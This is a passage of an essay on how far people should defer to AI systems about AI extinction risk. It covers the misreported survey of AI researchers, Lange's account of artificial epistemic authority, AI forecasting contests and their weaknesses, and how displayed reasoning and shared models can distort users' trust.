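Viewers also heard nothing about how much the answers varied. In the 2023 survey, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the version of the question, according to figures in DailyAI. The latest answers were almost two years old at the time of the broadcast, and most of the researchers invited had not replied.

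Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the 2023 survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but weak evidence for any exact figure.

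TVW's report also included LeCun's view that fears of an AI takeover are overblown, so its audience learned that experts disagree. Scher could have described the survey accurately in one sentence by saying that half of the AI researchers who answered in late 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would one day wipe out humanity or permanently leave it powerless.

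## Should AI systems count among the wiser?

A viewer who doubted what Scher said on TVW could have asked a chatbot for the exact wording of the survey question, then checked the answer by opening the survey. If she had also asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, she could not have checked the answer, and believing it would have meant deferring to the chatbot much as she might defer to Hinton or LeCun.

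### When is a machine an authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". On his account, a system must be much better placed than the user to answer questions in some field and able to help her answer them, but it doesn't need beliefs of its own. His best examples are narrow, such as systems that read medical scans and have done well in rigorous clinical tests. He thinks few current systems qualify, because they would have to stay accurate over time, allow regular checks and give users some way to notice errors.

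Lange rejects preemption even for systems that do qualify. He thinks users should weigh a system's output with their other evidence, as on the total evidence view, and he has three main worries about letting it replace that evidence:

- **Opacity.** Users can't see how a system reached its answer, and its past success may lead them to assume that it has already considered everything they know.
- **Self-reinforcing authority.** A system can influence what people read and believe, including the beliefs they would use to judge it.
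- **Few visible signs of failure.** A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but a system's wrong answers can look just like its right ones.

The first worry applies more to a scan reader than to a chatbot. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8, and it gave him a 7% chance, an explanation and a list of 212 sources. Few human experts show that much of their work, though the explanation may not describe how the system arrived at 7%.

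How much an AI system's authority reinforces itself depends on how many other sources a person uses. Someone who gets all her news through one assistant is much like Grundmann's patient in an isolated community, who can't find out what other doctors think. Someone who also reads newspapers has a better chance of noticing when the assistant is wrong.

Lange overstates the third worry. He himself notes that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options, and anyone can check for this sign of failure by asking again with the options reversed.

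He ends up with a rule that the user should defer unless:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to Grundmann's careful version of preemption than Lange's label suggests, because in ordinary cases the user simply believes the authority. But the chance of human extinction is not an ordinary case, because nobody has tested any system on such questions and the human authorities disagree. Lange's rule therefore gives the viewer no reason to defer to her chatbot about extinction.

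### Can AI forecast as well as the best people?

AI systems have a stronger claim to authority on questions about the next few months. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions" about published figures such as share prices, and the rest are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and can be about almost any event.

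In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, based on the data, several AI systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute added that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the human forecasts it used dated from 2024.

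Critics expanded on that last point. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. The AI systems have also answered different questions since then, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute also keeps testing new systems, and in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster warns that with enough attempts, some system will eventually pass the mark by chance.

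The most interesting objection is about copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts, worked out what someone would score by simply submitting the price. Higher scores are better:

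| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models did hardly better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the market price, and they did worse than copying the price when they were. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each did beat the price when its test was considered on its own. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the problem is not limited to AI. But a novice who reads a market price and then gets a similar number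 from an AI system may not have a second independent source.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the AI system's forecast was at one point below 90%. This is weak evidence, because when an event happens, the likelihood ratio between a 100% forecast and a 90% forecast is only 1.1.

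Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions during the same season, and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. In early 2025, the professionals won easily, by about 20 points. In spring 2026, they beat a team of the ten best systems by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by summer, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that these professionals are not its own Superforecasters, who combine their forecasts in teams.

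On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The cup's hundreds of entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

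These results make it reasonable to give a good AI forecasting system about as much weight as a skilled human forecaster on questions like those it has answered. They don't justify giving an ordinary chatbot as much weight, because most of the top systems add special research tools to the underlying models.

### What the contests leave out

The cup's questions included how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. All of them had answers within about four months. Questions about AI risk differ in at least three ways, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses.

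Many of these questions are conditional, such as whether a catastrophe would be less likely if governments slowed AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the article appeared in November 2026 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good answer to a conditional question may not show cause and effect. If governments slow AI down only after a frightening accident, catastrophe could be more likely when there is a slowdown than when there isn't, even if slowing down helps.

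Many of the questions are also about AI itself, and the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. Their failures could be a single run of bad luck, because advances in different AI abilities tend to come together. They could also come from the usual method of starting with how often something has happened before, which works badly when progress is unusually fast. Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't help. Experts at the institute told Alexander that it then raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences.

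Finally, the important questions are about decades rather than months, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over such periods.

Alexander also asked two AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look".

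His decision fits Lange's rule about untested fields. But the question about respiratory infections in 2040 was also far outside the tested range, and he was pleased when two AI systems and a human superforecaster gave similar answers to it. People more easily notice that a question is unsuitable after getting an unwelcome answer. A user can guard against this by deciding, before she asks, whether she would believe the system.

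### Reasons that persuade

Many AI systems display a "chain of thought", the text a model generates on the way to its answer, or a summary of that text. In November 2026, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argued in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text makes a system look like a thinker, but that people defer to the system because they believe it is cleverer than they are. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment of their own, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

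They do cite other researchers' studies of clinicians, in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some participants reported that "the model must know something I don't". In other experiments, on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people, who need the most help, relied too heavily on the AI when they saw explanations, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

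Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. About 88% of the answers she accepts are right. If explanations lead her to accept 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, she trusts the system more, but her trust is less well calibrated because only about 83% of the answers she accepts are right.

Lack and colleagues want to discourage companies from asking models to give users reasons at all. This seems too strong, because an argument can be sound even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its conclusion. A proof's validity, for example, doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The danger is greatest when the user can't assess the argument and takes its presence as a sign of expertise.

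AI systems might also become more persuasive than any human expert. Alexander quotes a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if this prediction is right, a chatbot could be better than an expert at changing what people believe about AI risk, because people can change their beliefs without acting against their interests.

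Greater persuasive skill makes a convincing argument weaker evidence. Suppose a human expert can make a convincing case 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. Her convincing case has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a novice's confidence in her conclusion from 50% to 67%. If an AI system can make a convincing case 98% of the time when it is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is about 1.03, and the novice's confidence should rise only to 51%. The novice may well feel more convinced by the AI system, even though its case is weaker evidence.

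Goldman's first test, how well each side argues, is therefore a poor way to judge AI systems. A user can see this by asking a chatbot for the best case that AI will cause extinction and then for the best case that it won't. If both are convincing, she should judge them by the facts they cite that she can check.

### Millions of users and a few models

If millions of people consult the same model about AI, they share its mistakes. A poll might then find that they all agree, but they would all be relying on one source.

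Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose everyone adopts the estimate of one of three equally accurate models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. By the earlier formula for the effective number of experts, these people together count as about 1.4 independent experts, and adding more people does not raise that number.

The forecasting contests give some indirect evidence about how much the systems' errors overlap. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best AI system alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten systems trailed by about 2. The systems must have made some different mistakes, or combining them wouldn't have helped. Teams of more than ten did worse than these smaller teams, and in the summer contest a team of all 274 systems trailed by about 12 points. But the larger teams included weaker systems, so their poor results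 don't show how much the errors overlapped.

Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. That suggests heavy reliance on a shared source, but it doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because two accurate forecasters will also agree with an accurate market. To measure how much the errors overlap, researchers would have to compare different models' mistakes on the same resolved questions, and ForecastBench publishes enough data to try this.

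Market prices may also become a less independent check. FutureSearch and one of Preseen's developers have both used AI to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. If AI systems use prices that other AI systems have helped to set, a mistake can spread among them, as in an information cascade. A user who compares her chatbot's answer with the market may then be comparing it with the output of a similar model.

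Language models' estimates of extinction risk may contain little independent opinion, because the models learn from text that people have written, including many pages by and about Hinton, Yudkowsky and LeCun. A model's estimate may therefore add nothing for someone who has already heard those three people's estimates, just as Barnett's character adds nothing when she adopts her friends' majority view.

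### Whose answer is it?

Lange suggests that artificial authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than human ones, because they operate "without social or economic pressures". But a model's maker may have a financial interest in what the model says, even though the model itself has none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide how to train the models that people ask about the dangers of these companies' products. As with the companies' public statements, it is hard to say whether their interests favour alarm or reassurance.

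The bias need not be deliberate. If a company rewards its model for answers that sound balanced, the model may present risk estimates of 1% and 20% as equally reasonable, whatever the evidence. Users are also less likely to notice a company's influence in a chatbot's neutral prose than in a speech by the company's chief executive.

Alexander worries that if AI systems start giving opinions without anyone having planned for it, the opinions will be those of technology companies, governments or angry crowds. He suggests choosing whichever method of forming opinions makes a system forecast best. This would make it harder for a company to insert its own views on questions that are soon settled. But two versions of a model could have identical forecasting scores even if one put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 20%. The scores would give the company no reason to prefer either version,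 so it could choose the one that suited it.

Comparing answers from several companies' models would reveal a bias specific to one company, but not one the whole industry shares. Embedded evaluators could learn more if companies let them examine whether training rewarded particular answers about AI risk.

The viewer can still use her chatbot to find the survey, explain its terms and list the people who disagree with Scher. This can save her hours of searching, and she can check each answer herself.
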